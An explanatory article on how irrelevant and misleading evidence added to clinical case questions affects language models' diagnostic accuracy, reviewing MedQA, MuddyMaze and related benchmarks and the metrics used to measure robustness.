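# Whether language models keep their diagnostic accuracy when irrelevant evidence is mixed into clinical case questions

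## Clinical case questions and what makes evidence irrelevant

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, do well on multiple-choice questions like those in medical licensing exams. Each question describes a patient in a short paragraph and asks, for example, for the most likely diagnosis. Recent experiments have tested whether models stay accurate when these descriptions include irrelevant evidence. Researchers add statements that have no bearing on the answer and measure how much less often the models choose the right option.

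In an invented case question, a 61-year-old man has a hot, swollen knee that began to hurt overnight. He has no fever, and he has twice had similar attacks in his big toe. The question also includes an irrelevant sentence, "His aunt keeps a parrot." It asks whether the most likely diagnosis is gout, pseudogout, rheumatoid arthritis or osteoarthritis. The answer is gout, and the parrot does not change it. A doctor would ignore that sentence, and the experiments measure how reliably a language model does the same.

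### The questions and the scoring

Exam writers call the written case a vignette. It usually gives the patient's age and sex, then the symptoms and the medical and family history, and then the physical examination and any test results. Each of these statements is an evidence item. In the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE), the standard form is one vignette, one question and four or more options, from which the candidate picks the best. According to USMLE's *Step 1 Test Question Formats*, the other options may be partially correct. The official answer therefore has to be better than the other options, but it need not be certain.

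Many of the experiments start from MedQA, a collection of questions from real and mock licensing exams introduced in *What Disease does this Patient Have?* (Jin, Pan and colleagues, 2020). Its English part has 12,723 USMLE-style questions, including 1,273 in the test set. Jin and colleagues randomly deleted one wrong option from each question, leaving four options. In a sample of 100 questions, 98 described a patient and the other two tested a single piece of knowledge. The average question is a little over 100 words long. The English questions are still in use, for example in *Medmarks* (2026), a suite of medical tests for language models.

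*Beyond MedQA* (Xiao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes exam cases as simplified and dense with useful information, whereas hospital records contain much that is redundant for any one question. This contrast is the main reason for adding irrelevant material to exam cases, but it is slightly overstated, because even unaltered exam questions contain some material that a good candidate has to set aside. For example, one question that Jin and colleagues print concerns a 27-year-old man with painful urination. White blood cells in his urine and a negative culture fit the right answer, the bacterium *Chlamydia trachomatis*. The vignette also mentions his type 1 diabetes and his mother's rheumatoid arthritis, which do not support that answer. Both are autoimmune diseases, so the examiner may well have included them to draw candidates towards lupus, a wrong option that is also an autoimmune disease.

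To score a language model, researchers give it the vignette, the question and the lettered options, and a program extracts the chosen letter from the reply. Some researchers ask for the letter alone, while others let the model write out its reasoning first. Accuracy is the number of correct answers divided by the number of questions, and random guessing among four options yields 25% on average. There is no partial credit, and a correct answer of gout earns the same point whether the model gives it a probability barely higher than pseudogout or close to 100%.

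In 2020 the best system Jin and colleagues tested answered 36.7% of the English test questions correctly. They gave no human score because medical students' results range from failing to nearly full marks. Recent models are near the top of that range. In the baseline runs of *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), ChatGPT 5 answered 92% of a sample of MedQA questions correctly, Gemini Pro 2.5 answered 89% and Claude 4.1 Opus 86%. The sample was small, and the 95% confidence intervals extend seven or eight points below these figures and four or five above them, so experimental results that depend on a change of two or three points call for caution.

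Researchers first test a model on the original questions to measure its clean accuracy. They then insert one or more irrelevant statements, often called distractors, into the same vignettes and retest it. The accuracy drop is the difference between the two scores.

### Irrelevance as a likelihood ratio

The parrot is clearly irrelevant to the knee, but other additions are harder to judge, so a definition of irrelevance helps. Medicine already has a standard measure of how much a finding should change the probability of a diagnosis, called the likelihood ratio.

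Take two candidate diagnoses, A and B, and write the current belief as odds, so that 4 to 1 means that A is four times as probable as B. The likelihood ratio of a new evidence item E is the probability of finding E in a patient with A, divided by the probability of finding E in a patient with B. Bayes' rule in its odds form is then a single multiplication:

posterior odds of A over B = prior odds of A over B × P(E | A) / P(E | B)

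Parikh, Parikh and colleagues (2009), in *Likelihood ratios*, teach the rule to eye doctors using glaucoma, where the two candidates are having the disease and not having it. About 2.5% of the population they consider has the disease, so the prior odds are roughly 0.03. Raised eye pressure has a likelihood ratio of 6.25, while optic disc damage and an abnormal nerve scan each have a ratio of 20. Multiplying the prior odds by all three ratios gives 75 to 1, or a probability of about 99%, whereas multiplying by a ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged.

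An evidence item is irrelevant to an exam question when its likelihood ratio is 1 between every two candidate diagnoses, given everything else in the case. Every pair has to be checked because an item that barely separates one pair may separate another. Stiff hands every morning, for example, would do little to distinguish gout from pseudogout, but would make rheumatoid arthritis more likely relative to both. The ratio also has to take the rest of the case into account because findings overlap. A second copy of the same X-ray report has a ratio of 1, however informative the first copy was, and multiplying in the first copy's ratio again would count the same fact twice.

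In the knee case, suppose the history has brought the odds of gout over pseudogout to 4 to 1. (Pseudogout is a similar disease in which the joint is inflamed by calcium crystals rather than the uric acid crystals of gout.) People with either disease are equally likely to have an aunt who keeps a parrot, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds stay at 4 to 1. If these were the only two possible diagnoses, the probability of gout would be 80% both before and after the remark about the aunt.

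Now suppose that someone copies a line from another patient's file into this man's, saying that an X-ray shows calcium deposits in the cartilage of the knee. Assume for this example that this finding is five times as common in pseudogout as in gout. The odds of gout then fall from 4 to 1 to 4 to 5, which lowers its probability from 80% to 44% and makes pseudogout the right answer. A model that switches to pseudogout has reasoned correctly from what it was given, but a researcher who kept the old answer key would count the switch as an error.

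Whether a statement is irrelevant depends on the question as well as on the statement. Parrots can carry the bacterium that causes psittacosis, a lung infection. If the man had come in with a cough and a fever after a week at his aunt's house, the parrot would have been a clue. Nobody can judge a statement irrelevant without looking at the case it is being added to and the diagnoses offered as answers.

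This definition concerns facts about the patient, but an exam candidate also knows that an examiner chose to mention those facts. Examiners seldom include a detail such as a parrot without a reason, so it is sensible for a candidate to wonder why it is there. A language model that has learned from thousands of exam questions may have picked up the same habit. *Medical large language models are easily distracted* (Vishwanath, Alyakin and colleagues, 2025) includes a case to which the researchers had added a patient's joke about single-stranded DNA. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, called the joke a "hint" and chose the option that contained the phrase "single-stranded DNA". This is plainly wrong as medicine, but more reasonable as a guess about why an examiner would include the joke. Accuracy alone cannot show whether the model failed to see that the joke was medically irrelevant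 or misjudged the examiner's reason for including it.

### Misleading evidence and extra wrong options

The copied X-ray line is misleading evidence, meaning a statement about the patient that favours a wrong diagnosis. An irrelevant statement may bring a wrong diagnosis to mind, but it does not make that diagnosis more likely. Vishwanath and colleagues give the example "The patient's zodiac sign is Cancer", for use in a question where cancer is one of the wrong options. The word may steer a model towards that option, but a zodiac sign is no evidence of a tumour, so the likelihood ratio stays at or very near 1. A sentence written to steer a model towards a wrong option in this way is a targeted distractor. A random distractor is one that researchers draw by chance from unrelated material, without regard to the options.

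Researchers often check that an addition is answer-preserving, meaning that the correct answer stays correct, but this is a weaker condition than irrelevance. If the borrowed finding had a ratio of 1 to 2 instead of 1 to 5, the odds of gout over pseudogout would fall from 4 to 1 to 4 to 2. Gout would still be the right answer, though a careful doctor would be less sure of it. With two more independent findings of the same strength, the odds would be 4 to 8. Each finding would have passed the check by itself, but together they would overturn the diagnosis. This is a risk when researchers draw findings at random from other patients' cases and add several to one vignette, since a chance finding can favour a wrong option as easily as the right one. They therefore have to check the whole addition rather than each finding separately.

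Extra wrong options are different from irrelevant evidence, but the two are easily confused because exam writers call a wrong option a "distractor". *CLEAR* (Guo, Yan and colleagues, 2026) uses the word in that sense. It keeps the description of the patient the same and changes the list of answers. It tested 17 models on questions from MedQA and two other collections, first offering the right answer beside a single wrong option, then putting further wrong options back one at a time. On MedQA, a small model with 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers a model learns in training) lost 14 percentage points when the second wrong option was added and another 7 with the third. A model of the same family with 72 billion parameters lost 7 and then 4.

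Some of the accuracy lost when answer options are added is arithmetic. Guessing scores 50% with two options, 33% with three and 25% with four, so accuracy falls by about 17 points and then about 8. The small model's losses are close to these. An irrelevant sentence in the vignette leaves the guessing rate at 25%, so a drop in accuracy there needs another explanation. Bayes' rule leads to the same conclusion. Adding septic arthritis to the options for the swollen knee introduces another possible diagnosis but no new evidence, so the odds of gout over pseudogout stay at 4 to 1.

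Guo and colleagues also replaced the right answer with "None of the above." On difficult real cases from a medical journal, which ask what the doctor should do next, GPT-5.2 chose it only about half the time and otherwise picked a wrong option. This is a serious finding about whether models will reject a bad list of answers, but it doesn't show how they handle irrelevant statements about the patient. Headlines about "noise" in medical questions can easily confuse the two.

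### From school arithmetic to medicine

The concern about irrelevant statements came from school arithmetic. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, built a dataset called GSM-IC by taking 100 word problems that models of the day could solve and adding one irrelevant sentence to each, in many variants. In one problem, Jessica is six years older than Claire, who will be 20 in two years. The added sentence compares Jessica's age with that of Claire's father two decades earlier, which doesn't change the answer that Jessica is 24. When asked to reason step by step, Codex, an OpenAI model older than ChatGPT, solved 95% of the original problems and 72.4% of the altered ones. It solved every sampled variant of only 6 of the 100 problems. Sentences on the same topic as the problem lowered accuracy more than sentences about something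 else, and telling the model to feel free to ignore irrelevant information raised accuracy by about five points. Shi and colleagues also cited psychological studies in which irrelevant information lowered the scores of children and even some adults. The models they tested are now long out of date, but Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, still found the effect in later models with a more tightly controlled set of problems.

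The original test used arithmetic problems, whose answers follow from the numbers, so Shi and colleagues could check by hand that each added sentence left the answer unchanged. In a clinical case, the likelihood ratio of an added statement is a medical judgement, and people can interpret the same drop in accuracy in two ways. Vishwanath and colleagues favour the interpretation that language models cannot tell relevant from irrelevant clinical information. The other interpretation is that capable models mostly ignore irrelevant statements, and that the large drops come from weaker models or from additions that were not strictly irrelevant.

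## An experiment that adds random evidence at three levels of difficulty

*Dialogue is Better Than Monologue* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, first posted January 2025, current version March 2026) presents MuddyMaze, a test that mixes random distractors into clinical cases at three levels of difficulty. Its scores do not measure diagnostic accuracy, because the model is given the correct answer at the start and has to pick out the statements that support it and put them in order. However, the test varies the number of distractors separately from the difficulty of the case, a design that seems well suited to showing whether irrelevant evidence harms diagnosis.

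### From exam question to evidence pool

Liu and colleagues split the vignette of an ordinary multiple-choice question into two parts. The opening sentence becomes the background, and the rest becomes the gold evidence, meaning the sentences that the answer key counts as support. They keep the question, attach the correct answer, and remove the wrong options. At higher noise levels, they add some random evidence to the gold evidence as distractors. The resulting evidence pool is a numbered list in scrambled order.

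In one printed case, a 67-year-old man with bladder cancer has had ringing in his ear for two days. The question is how the drug causing his symptoms produces its intended benefit, and the given answer is that it cross-links DNA. At noise level 0, the pool has two sentences. Sentence 0 reports a hearing test showing a loss of 45 decibels, and sentence 1 reports that the man had his first course of chemotherapy a week ago. The prompt tells the model to choose two sentences and list them in logical order. The gold order is 1, 0, with the chemotherapy before the hearing loss.

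Liu and colleagues score the list in two ways. Their stricter measure, Multi-Hop Accuracy, is the share of places in the list that hold the right sentence:

position score = places holding the right sentence / number of gold sentences

The looser measure, Single-Wise Accuracy, gives credit for keeping neighbouring sentences together, in either order:

pair score = gold neighbours that the model also lists side by side / (number of gold sentences − 1)

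A model without extra training listed the two sentences as 0, 1, so its position score was 0% and its pair score was 100%. Its explanation of the case was still correct, and included the fact that hearing loss is a known side effect of some chemotherapy drugs. Liu and colleagues treat its answer as shallow pattern-matching because the cause should come before the effect. That judgment is harsh, since the model found both sentences and connected them correctly. The gold order is also just the order of the original vignette, and a doctor could reasonably start from the hearing test and work back to the drug.

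The problem grows with longer lists. Another printed case concerns a confused 46-year-old man whose given diagnosis is benzodiazepine intoxication. The pool has eight sentences, all of them gold, and the model has to return eight. A model trained by Liu and colleagues returned all eight but put only one in the right place, for a position score of 12.5%. Random shuffling would give the same score on average. The gold list begins with where the man was found and ends with his blood alcohol level and a normal heart tracing (ECG), which is the usual order of an exam vignette. It's hard to see why a normal ECG must logically come after a blood alcohol level. At noise level 0 there are no irrelevant sentences to reject, so the position score can only measure ordering.

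Suppose that sentences from the intoxication case are added to the pool for the man with bladder cancer. Noise level 1 might add "An ECG shows no abnormalities." The prompt still asks for two sentences, so the model has to leave one out. Level 3 might also add the normal pupils and the blood alcohol result, and the model would have to find two gold sentences among five. If it listed the chemotherapy and then the ECG, its position score would be 50%, but the reverse order would score 0%, although the error about relevance is the same.

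In the one-round version of the test, described above, the model gives the whole list at once. In the multi-round version, it picks one sentence at a time, and each sentence is added to the background before the model picks the next. Liu and colleagues designed the multi-round version to resemble a doctor gathering evidence step by step. They also compare giving the model the answer first to medical *Jeopardy* contests, where players hear a clinical clue and respond with the name of a disease. The comparison is weak because those players still have to work out the diagnosis.

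### The tiers and the noise levels

The three tiers follow the stages of the USMLE. Step 1 covers basic science, Step 2 clinical reasoning, and Step 3 readiness for independent practice. MuddyMaze's Basic tier uses the Step 1 questions in MedQA's test set. The Advanced tier combines MedQA's Step 2 and Step 3 questions with similar ones from Medbullets, an online study platform. The Challenge tier uses real cases from the Clinical Challenge feature of *JAMA*, the journal of the American Medical Association.

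Liu and colleagues do not state how many items each tier contains, but the source collections set an upper limit. *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Answering and Explaining Challenging Medical Questions* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2024) reports 679 Step 1 questions and 594 Step 2 and 3 questions in MedQA's test set, plus 308 questions collected from Medbullets and 1,524 from *JAMA*. If MuddyMaze uses all of these questions, it has 679 Basic items, 902 Advanced items and 1,524 Challenge items. Sampling error would then be at most about four percentage points either way for a Basic score and less for the others. The released dataset, JesseLiu's *MedQA_Maze*, was little help with the count in March 2025, when it had a folder for each tier and a 48-byte README file.

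The noise level is the number of distractors in the pool. Liu and colleagues give full results for levels 0, 1 and 3, and some of their charts extend to 5. They draw the distractors from unrelated clinical material. In an earlier version of the paper, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) report that different distractors affected the models to different degrees, so they gave every model the same ones. This makes the comparison between models fairer, but the scores depend on a single draw, and without repeated draws it is impossible to say how much another set would have changed them.

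### What happened to the scores

Liu and colleagues tested Meta's Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. The table gives their one-round scores, in percent, before any extra training.

| Tier | Model | Position score, level 0 | Level 1 | Level 3 | Pair score, level 0 | Level 1 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | Llama | 27.1 | 35.3 | 24.8 | 41.0 | 41.7 | 28.6 |
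| Basic | Qwen | 28.0 | 37.2 | 33.4 | 38.5 | 54.3 | 40.2 |
| Advanced | Llama | 10.9 | 18.2 | 15.1 | 19.3 | 31.8 | 26.0 |
| Advanced | Qwen | 14.5 | 33.9 | 30.0 | 25.6 | 55.8 | 41.3 |
| Challenge | Llama | 10.2 | 29.3 | 22.7 | 20.3 | 55.9 | 43.6 |
| Challenge | Qwen | 11.9 | 40.4 | 28.0 | 21.2 | 67.6 | 46.3 |

Every score rises with the first distractor, then falls between level 1 and level 3. Only Llama on the Basic tier ends below its clean score. On the Challenge tier, Qwen's position score more than triples with one distractor and is still more than double its clean score with three.

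Liu and colleagues do not explain the rise, which is too large to be sampling error. Adding a distractor should make the task slightly harder, because it lowers the chance of guessing correctly. If a pool has N gold sentences and n distractors, a model that fills the N places at random puts the right sentence in any given place with probability 1/(N + n). With eight gold sentences, guessing would score 12.5% at level 0, 11.1% at level 1 and 9.1% at level 3. The clean Challenge scores of 10% to 12% are about what guessing would score with eight to ten sentences, and there is no obvious way for one distractor to raise the score to 40%.

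The most likely explanation is that the noisy items differ from the clean ones in some other way. They may have fewer gold sentences, which makes the order easier to guess, or their sentences may appear in something closer to the gold order. The results by tier also suggest this. At level 0 the Basic items are by far the easiest, as expected, but at level 1 Qwen does best on the Challenge items. Whatever the cause, the difference between the clean and noisy scores here is not a safe measure of the effect of noise, since it would imply that irrelevant evidence usually helps.

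Comparing level 1 with level 3 is safer, provided that those two sets of items match. Over that range, Llama's position score falls most on the easiest tier, by 10 points on Basic, compared with 3 on Advanced and 7 on Challenge. Qwen's falls most on the hardest tier, by 12 points on Challenge, compared with 4 on each of the others. Drops from different starting scores are hard to compare, which is a general problem in measuring robustness. Some of the fall would also occur even if the models were no worse at recognising irrelevant evidence, because with two gold sentences, going from one distractor to three lowers the guessing rate from 33% to 20%. Guessing rates fell in the same way when Guo and colleagues added wrong options to a question.

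### Training on dialogues

Liu and colleagues built MuddyMaze mainly to test a training method. They argue that medical models learn from exam questions and articles, which present all the facts at once, whereas doctors collect facts in conversation and revise their ideas as they go. They therefore used Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, to rewrite 10,200 MedQA training questions and 12,000 medical articles as conversations between a doctor and a patient. In one rewritten question, about a pregnant woman with burning urination, the doctor asks about her history over several turns, measures her temperature and blood pressure, and finally recommends the antibiotic that was the correct answer to the original question.

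Liu and colleagues then trained the two small models to predict the doctor's next turn from the conversation so far. They used the usual objective of predicting text word by word, but counted only the doctor's words towards the error. They also trained other copies of the models on the original questions, the original articles or both, with matching settings in each comparison.

The next table shows the position scores that Liu and colleagues published, averaged here over both models and all three tiers.

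| Training material | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.1 | 32.4 | 25.7 |
| Exam questions | 12.0 | 17.3 | 14.5 |
| The same questions as dialogues | 20.3 | 45.6 | 27.4 |
| Articles | 19.6 | 41.7 | 28.6 |
| The same articles as dialogues | 19.4 | 45.3 | 31.0 |
| Questions and articles | 14.5 | 28.4 | 23.1 |
| Both as dialogues | 20.4 | 45.6 | 32.1 |

On this test, training on both kinds of dialogue raised the average score by about 3 points without distractors, 13 points with one and 6 points with three. At level 3, Llama gained 11 points on average, while Qwen gained less than 2.

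The paper's abstract gives a bigger headline figure, reporting that dialogue training beat training on exam questions by 16.1 points in the one-round test and 4.1 in the multi-round test. Much of the 16.1-point gap arose because training on exam questions pushed the models' scores well below where they had started. Practice at giving a single option probably makes a model worse at writing an ordered list of sentence numbers. In an extreme case from the earlier version of the paper, Liu and colleagues report that the small Llama's multi-round position score on the Basic tier fell from 25% to under 3% after training on plain questions and articles. A drop that large looks more like a failure to follow the required format than a loss of medical reasoning.

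The articles are a better test of the dialogue format, because training on plain articles did no such damage. Rewriting them as dialogues made no difference at level 0, but added 4 points at level 1 and 2 points at level 3. Most of the improvement over the untrained models came from the articles themselves.

Dialogue training also did not make the models less sensitive to additional distractors. Between levels 1 and 3, the untrained models lost about 7 points on average, and the models trained on both kinds of dialogue lost about 13. The trained models still finished higher because they started from a much higher score at level 1. They order evidence better with or without noise, which is a more accurate description than Liu and colleagues' claim that they remain robust with noisy inputs.

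Dialogue-trained models also beat an untrained model instructed to reason step by step, and in the multi-round test they matched or beat models trained on an existing collection of doctor–patient conversations. On ordinary questions from MedQA and two other collections, Liu and colleagues found that training on dialogues gave higher accuracy than training on the plain text. Those questions had no added distractors, so the experiment does not show whether dialogue training would help a model choose the right diagnosis when irrelevant evidence is present.

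### Whether the distractors are irrelevant

A sentence drawn from another patient's case can easily read as a finding about this one. Vignettes refer to the patient as "he" or "she", so a sentence such as "His pupils are normal" would fit almost any man. Some sentences would be obviously out of place, such as one about a pregnancy in the case of a 67-year-old man, but a reader could not tell that a pulse or blood pressure came from another case.

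Most borrowed findings would do no harm, but one could. Suppose the sentence "He received intravenous gentamicin for two weeks last month" were added to the case of the man with bladder cancer. Gentamicin is an antibiotic that can also damage hearing, and it works by interfering with protein production in bacteria. In an ordinary exam question, the sentence would be misleading evidence because it would add a second possible cause of his hearing loss and so support a different answer. MuddyMaze supplies the answer, so the distractor cannot change it, but the sentence would still be relevant to the case, and the scoring ignores that.

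Chance can also produce the opposite error, in which a model reasons well but loses points for choosing a borrowed sentence. For example, a borrowed sentence saying that the man was taking cisplatin, a chemotherapy drug that cross-links DNA and often damages hearing, would support the given answer better than either gold sentence.

The gold evidence has a similar weakness, because whether a sentence counts as gold depends partly on where it came from rather than on its likelihood ratio. Liu and colleagues describe a clean pool as containing only directly relevant evidence, but in their printed cases every sentence after the first counts as gold. By that rule, even the diabetes and family history in Jin and colleagues' question about *Chlamydia* would apparently be gold. The normal ECG counts as supporting evidence in the intoxication case but would count as noise if someone copied it into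 another case.

A clinician could catch many of these problems by reading the pools, but Liu and colleagues report no such check. Instead, 32 people, including medical students, rated how completely the training dialogues preserved the original text. They gave full marks to 79% of the dialogues made from questions and 74% of those made from case reports. Twenty specialists later reviewed another 500 dialogues and rated 76% as fully covering the source. One dialogue in which the doctor tells the patient that he has died still passed review, because it included all the facts from the source.

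In *Understanding the Limitations of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, a study from Amazon, clinicians validated the irrelevant information that the researchers added to MedQA questions. The study also scored the diagnosis itself, so it is a more direct test than MuddyMaze of whether models keep their diagnostic accuracy. Across its nine models, the largest drop in accuracy from any of the changes it tried, which included rewording and abbreviations, was 9.4%.

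### What separates the tiers, and which models took the test

The tiers are meant to increase in difficulty, but they also differ in other ways, including length. By Chen and colleagues' count, the average question is 137 tokens long in MedQA (a token is roughly a word), 163 in Medbullets and 371 in *JAMA*. A longer case usually has more sentences to put in order, which lowers the position score even for a model that interprets the case correctly. The same number of distractors also makes up a smaller share of a longer case. Three distractors outnumber the gold evidence in the bladder cancer case, but would be a small part of a long *JAMA* case.

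The questions also differ in kind. Step 1 questions often ask about a mechanism, like the one about DNA, whereas the *JAMA* cases ask for a diagnosis or what the doctor should do next. *JAMA*'s editors chose those cases because they were difficult or unusual, and many come from dermatology and ophthalmology, where pictures can matter a great deal. Chen and colleagues removed the pictures to make the cases usable with text-only models, so some of the difficulty may come from missing evidence, a separate problem from irrelevant evidence.

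It isn't clear that the tiers get progressively harder for language models. When Chen and colleagues asked seven models to answer the questions in the ordinary way, most did about as well on Step 2 and 3 questions as on Step 1. GPT-4 answered 77.8% of the Step 1 questions correctly and 79.6% of the Step 2 and 3 questions. It scored similarly on Medbullets (66.2%) and *JAMA* (67.3%). Results for later models are mixed. In *Second Opinion Matters* (2025), OpenAI's o3 scored 96.2% on Step 1 and 91.5% on the later steps, but GPT-4o did slightly better on the later steps than on Step 1.

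In *Shallow Robustness, Deep Vulnerabilities*, Manczak, Lin and colleagues (2025) made the same split in MedQA and found a clearer difference. They let five models answer each question, then showed them further text that favoured another diagnosis or cast doubt on the right one, and asked again. All five lost a larger share of their accuracy on Step 2 and 3 questions than on Step 1. GPT-4.1, for example, lost 36.5% of its accuracy on Step 2 and 3 questions and 30.4% on Step 1. This experiment tested whether models could be persuaded to abandon a correct answer, so it cannot resolve MuddyMaze's uneven results with random distractors.

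The models in MuddyMaze are also small and old. Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-3B each have about 3 billion parameters and date from September 2024. The smallest model that Manczak and colleagues tested, a 4-billion-parameter medical model, answered 64.2% of unaltered MedQA questions correctly, while GPT-4.1 answered 92.5%. The largest model tested in either version of the MuddyMaze paper is the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, and Liu and colleagues report its benchmark scores only in the earlier version. Its one-round position scores were 33.0% on the Basic tier, 15.3% on the Advanced and 11.9% on the Challenge, apparently without distractors. Those are at most a few points above the 3-billion-parameter Llama's scores without distractors, and dialogue training changed each of them by about a point or less.

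## How robustness to added evidence is measured

MuddyMaze's results were hard to interpret partly because the models started from different scores, and tests that score the diagnosis itself have the same problem. Most of these tests report only the drop in accuracy. This number is easy to understand, but two models with the same drop can behave very differently, and a small drop may be no more than the usual variation between two runs of the same test. Researchers can use several other measures, and their choice can change which model looks more robust.

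### Drops and flips

The two simplest measures compare overall scores:

accuracy drop = clean accuracy − accuracy with distractors

relative drop = accuracy drop / clean accuracy

Suppose a model answers 600 of 1,000 questions correctly, and 570 after researchers add a distractor to each one. Its accuracy drops by 3 percentage points, a relative drop of 5%. Shi and colleagues used the relative scale in their arithmetic test, dividing accuracy with distractors by accuracy without them. Codex's accuracy fell from 95% to 72.4%, so it scored 76% on their measure, a relative drop of 24%.

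Neither formula corrects for guessing. With four options, guessing scores 25% on average, so a model that falls from 40% on the clean questions to 30% with added evidence loses two-thirds of its advantage over chance, while one that falls from 90% to 80% loses about 15% of it.

Overall scores also hide changes that cancel out. In this example, 60 questions go from right to wrong and 30 go from wrong to right, but the overall score shows only a net loss of 30 correct answers. To find all 90 changes, researchers have to compare the model's answers to each question with and without the added evidence.

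| | Right with distractor | Wrong with distractor | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right when clean | 540 | 60 | 600 |
| Wrong when clean | 30 | 370 | 400 |
| Total | 570 | 430 | 1,000 |

A negative flip is a change from a right answer to a wrong one, and a positive flip is the reverse. Here 90 questions (9%) flipped, three times the drop in accuracy. Another model might have 180 negative flips and 150 positive ones. Its accuracy would also drop by 3 points, but a third of its results would have changed because of the irrelevant evidence or by chance.

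The negative flip rate counts only the harmful changes. It comes from research on software updates, where a new version of a model can fail on items that the old one handled correctly. *Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) divides the negative flips by all the test items, which gives 60/1,000, or 6%, in the example. *Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models* (Restrepo, Ktena and colleagues, 2026) tests models that interpret chest X-rays together with written reports. It divides the negative flips by the items that were right at baseline, which gives 60/600, or 10%. Both papers use the same name, so a reader has to check the formula before comparing figures.

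Comparing the negative flip rate with the drop in accuracy can also catch mistakes. Positive flips can only offset negative ones, so the share of answers that change from right to wrong must be at least as large as the drop. When Restrepo and colleagues replaced the written report with one from a patient with the opposite diagnosis, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83% to 18%. At least 65% of all its answers, or 78% of those that were originally right, must therefore have become wrong. The published negative flip rate is 62%, which is too low for either denominator.

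The highest possible negative flip rate also depends on how often the model is wrong after the change. Yan and colleagues therefore propose a relative version:

relative negative flip rate = (negative flips / all items) / (clean accuracy × error rate with distractors)

The denominator is the share of negative flips expected if the two sets of results were independent. In the example it is 0.60 × 0.43 = 0.258, so the relative rate is 0.06/0.258, or about 23%. Most of the model's errors with distractors are on questions it also got wrong without them.

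### Testing whether a drop is real

McNemar's test is a standard way to judge paired results like these, and it uses only the flips. If distractors made no difference overall, a flip would be equally likely in either direction, like the toss of a fair coin. With b negative flips and c positive flips, the statistic is:

(b − c)² / (b + c) = (60 − 30)² / 90 = 10

A value above 3.84 would occur by chance less than 5% of the time, and a value of 10 or more less than 0.2%, so the 3-point drop is very unlikely to be due to chance. For the model with 180 negative and 150 positive flips, the drop is the same size but the statistic is 900/330, or 2.7, so the drop could easily be due to chance.

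Using the same questions in both conditions makes the estimate of the drop more precise. If the scores of 60% and 57% came from two separate sets of 1,000 questions, the 95% confidence interval for the drop would run from about −1 to 7 points. With the same 1,000 questions in both conditions and only 90 answers changing between right and wrong, it runs from about 1 to 5 points. Readers can't calculate this narrower interval if a paper reports only the two overall scores. A significant result on McNemar's test also doesn't show that a drop is large enough to matter, because with enough questions even a tiny drop would be statistically significant.

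### Answers that move to the targeted option

With targeted distractors, researchers can count how often the model chooses the targeted option:

targeted shift = share choosing the targeted option with the distractor − share choosing it without

The second term is necessary because models sometimes choose the targeted option even without the distractor. In *EXCISE*, Hong, Son and colleagues (2026) built MEDQA-TD, a version of MedQA with targeted distractors. When the distractors were jokes and figures of speech, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 61.7% to 39.2%. The rate at which it chose the targeted option rose from 17.4% to 45.8%, a shift of 28.4 points.

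The shift is about 6 points larger than the accuracy drop. Since the answer shares add up to 100%, the extra points must have come from the other wrong options. A distractor can move a model from one wrong diagnosis to another without changing its accuracy or its flip count.

Llama chose the targeted wrong option on 17.4% of the clean questions, which is fairly high. If its wrong answers had been spread evenly over the three wrong options, each would have received about 13%. Hong and colleagues kept the distractor sentences that worked best on another model, GPT-OSS-120B, which probably favoured options that models were already likely to choose. Counting every choice of the targeted option as an effect of the distractor would have overstated that effect by more than half.

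All of these measures miss a distractor that weakens a right answer without changing it. Researchers could detect this effect by measuring how much the distractor changes the gap between the model's scores for the right option and the highest-scoring wrong option, known as the margin. However, many commercial models do not provide these scores.

### More distractors and more versions

Plotting accuracy against the amount of irrelevant evidence can show whether accuracy falls gradually or all at once. Suppose two models both drop from 80% to 70% when five distractors are added. One loses 2 points with each distractor, while the other loses all 10 with the first. Their average loss per distractor is the same, but removing four of the five would help only the first model.

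Restrepo and colleagues measured such a curve by adding up to five old reports, supposedly irrelevant, to each chest X-ray case. With all five, the accuracy of LLaVA 1.5, an open model, fell from 79% to 66%, while GPT-5's fell from 86% to 84%. However, the reports differed in kind. Most covered other parts of the body, such as the brain or the knee, but one was an earlier chest X-ray with the opposite finding, which a doctor might reasonably take into account. A curve measures the effect of quantity only if the added items are of the same kind at every level. The questions must also be the same at every level, and MuddyMaze may not have met this condition, since its scores rose after the first distractor.

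*MedDialBench* (Luo, Jiang and Wu, 2026), in which five models questioned simulated patients, found both shapes of curve. The patients gave misleading rather than irrelevant evidence, so the results are only an illustration here. When patients misunderstood their illness, average accuracy fell by 5.9 points at the moderate level and 10.3 at the extreme level. When patients were inconsistent, it fell by 3.1 points at the moderate level, where they occasionally contradicted themselves, and 22.4 at the extreme level, where they invented symptoms. Testing only the moderate level would have made inconsistency look like the smaller problem. There were only 85 cases, so each is worth 1.2 points and the 3.1-point fall is uncertain.

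Another approach is to ask for the right answer every time. Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues (2026), in *ReMedQA*, put each medical question to a model in seven versions and define two measures:

ReAcc = questions answered correctly in all versions / all questions

ReCon = questions given the same answer in all versions / all questions

The seven versions are the original, five with changes to the options or the instructions, and one with no options. None of them adds evidence, so the published scores do not measure resistance to distractors. But the formulas would work just as well for seven copies of a case, each with a different distractor. Shi and colleagues had already used the same idea as ReAcc in their arithmetic test, counting the problems that a model solved no matter which sentence they added.

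GPT-5-mini's accuracy averaged 84.4% over the seven versions, but its ReAcc was 58.0% and its ReCon 62.8%. Much of the gap between accuracy and ReAcc comes from one version, in which "None of the provided options" replaces the right answer. GPT-5-mini scored 64.1% on that version, so its ReAcc could not have exceeded that figure. If its errors on the seven versions had been unrelated, its ReAcc would have been only about 29%, which means the errors were concentrated on the same questions.

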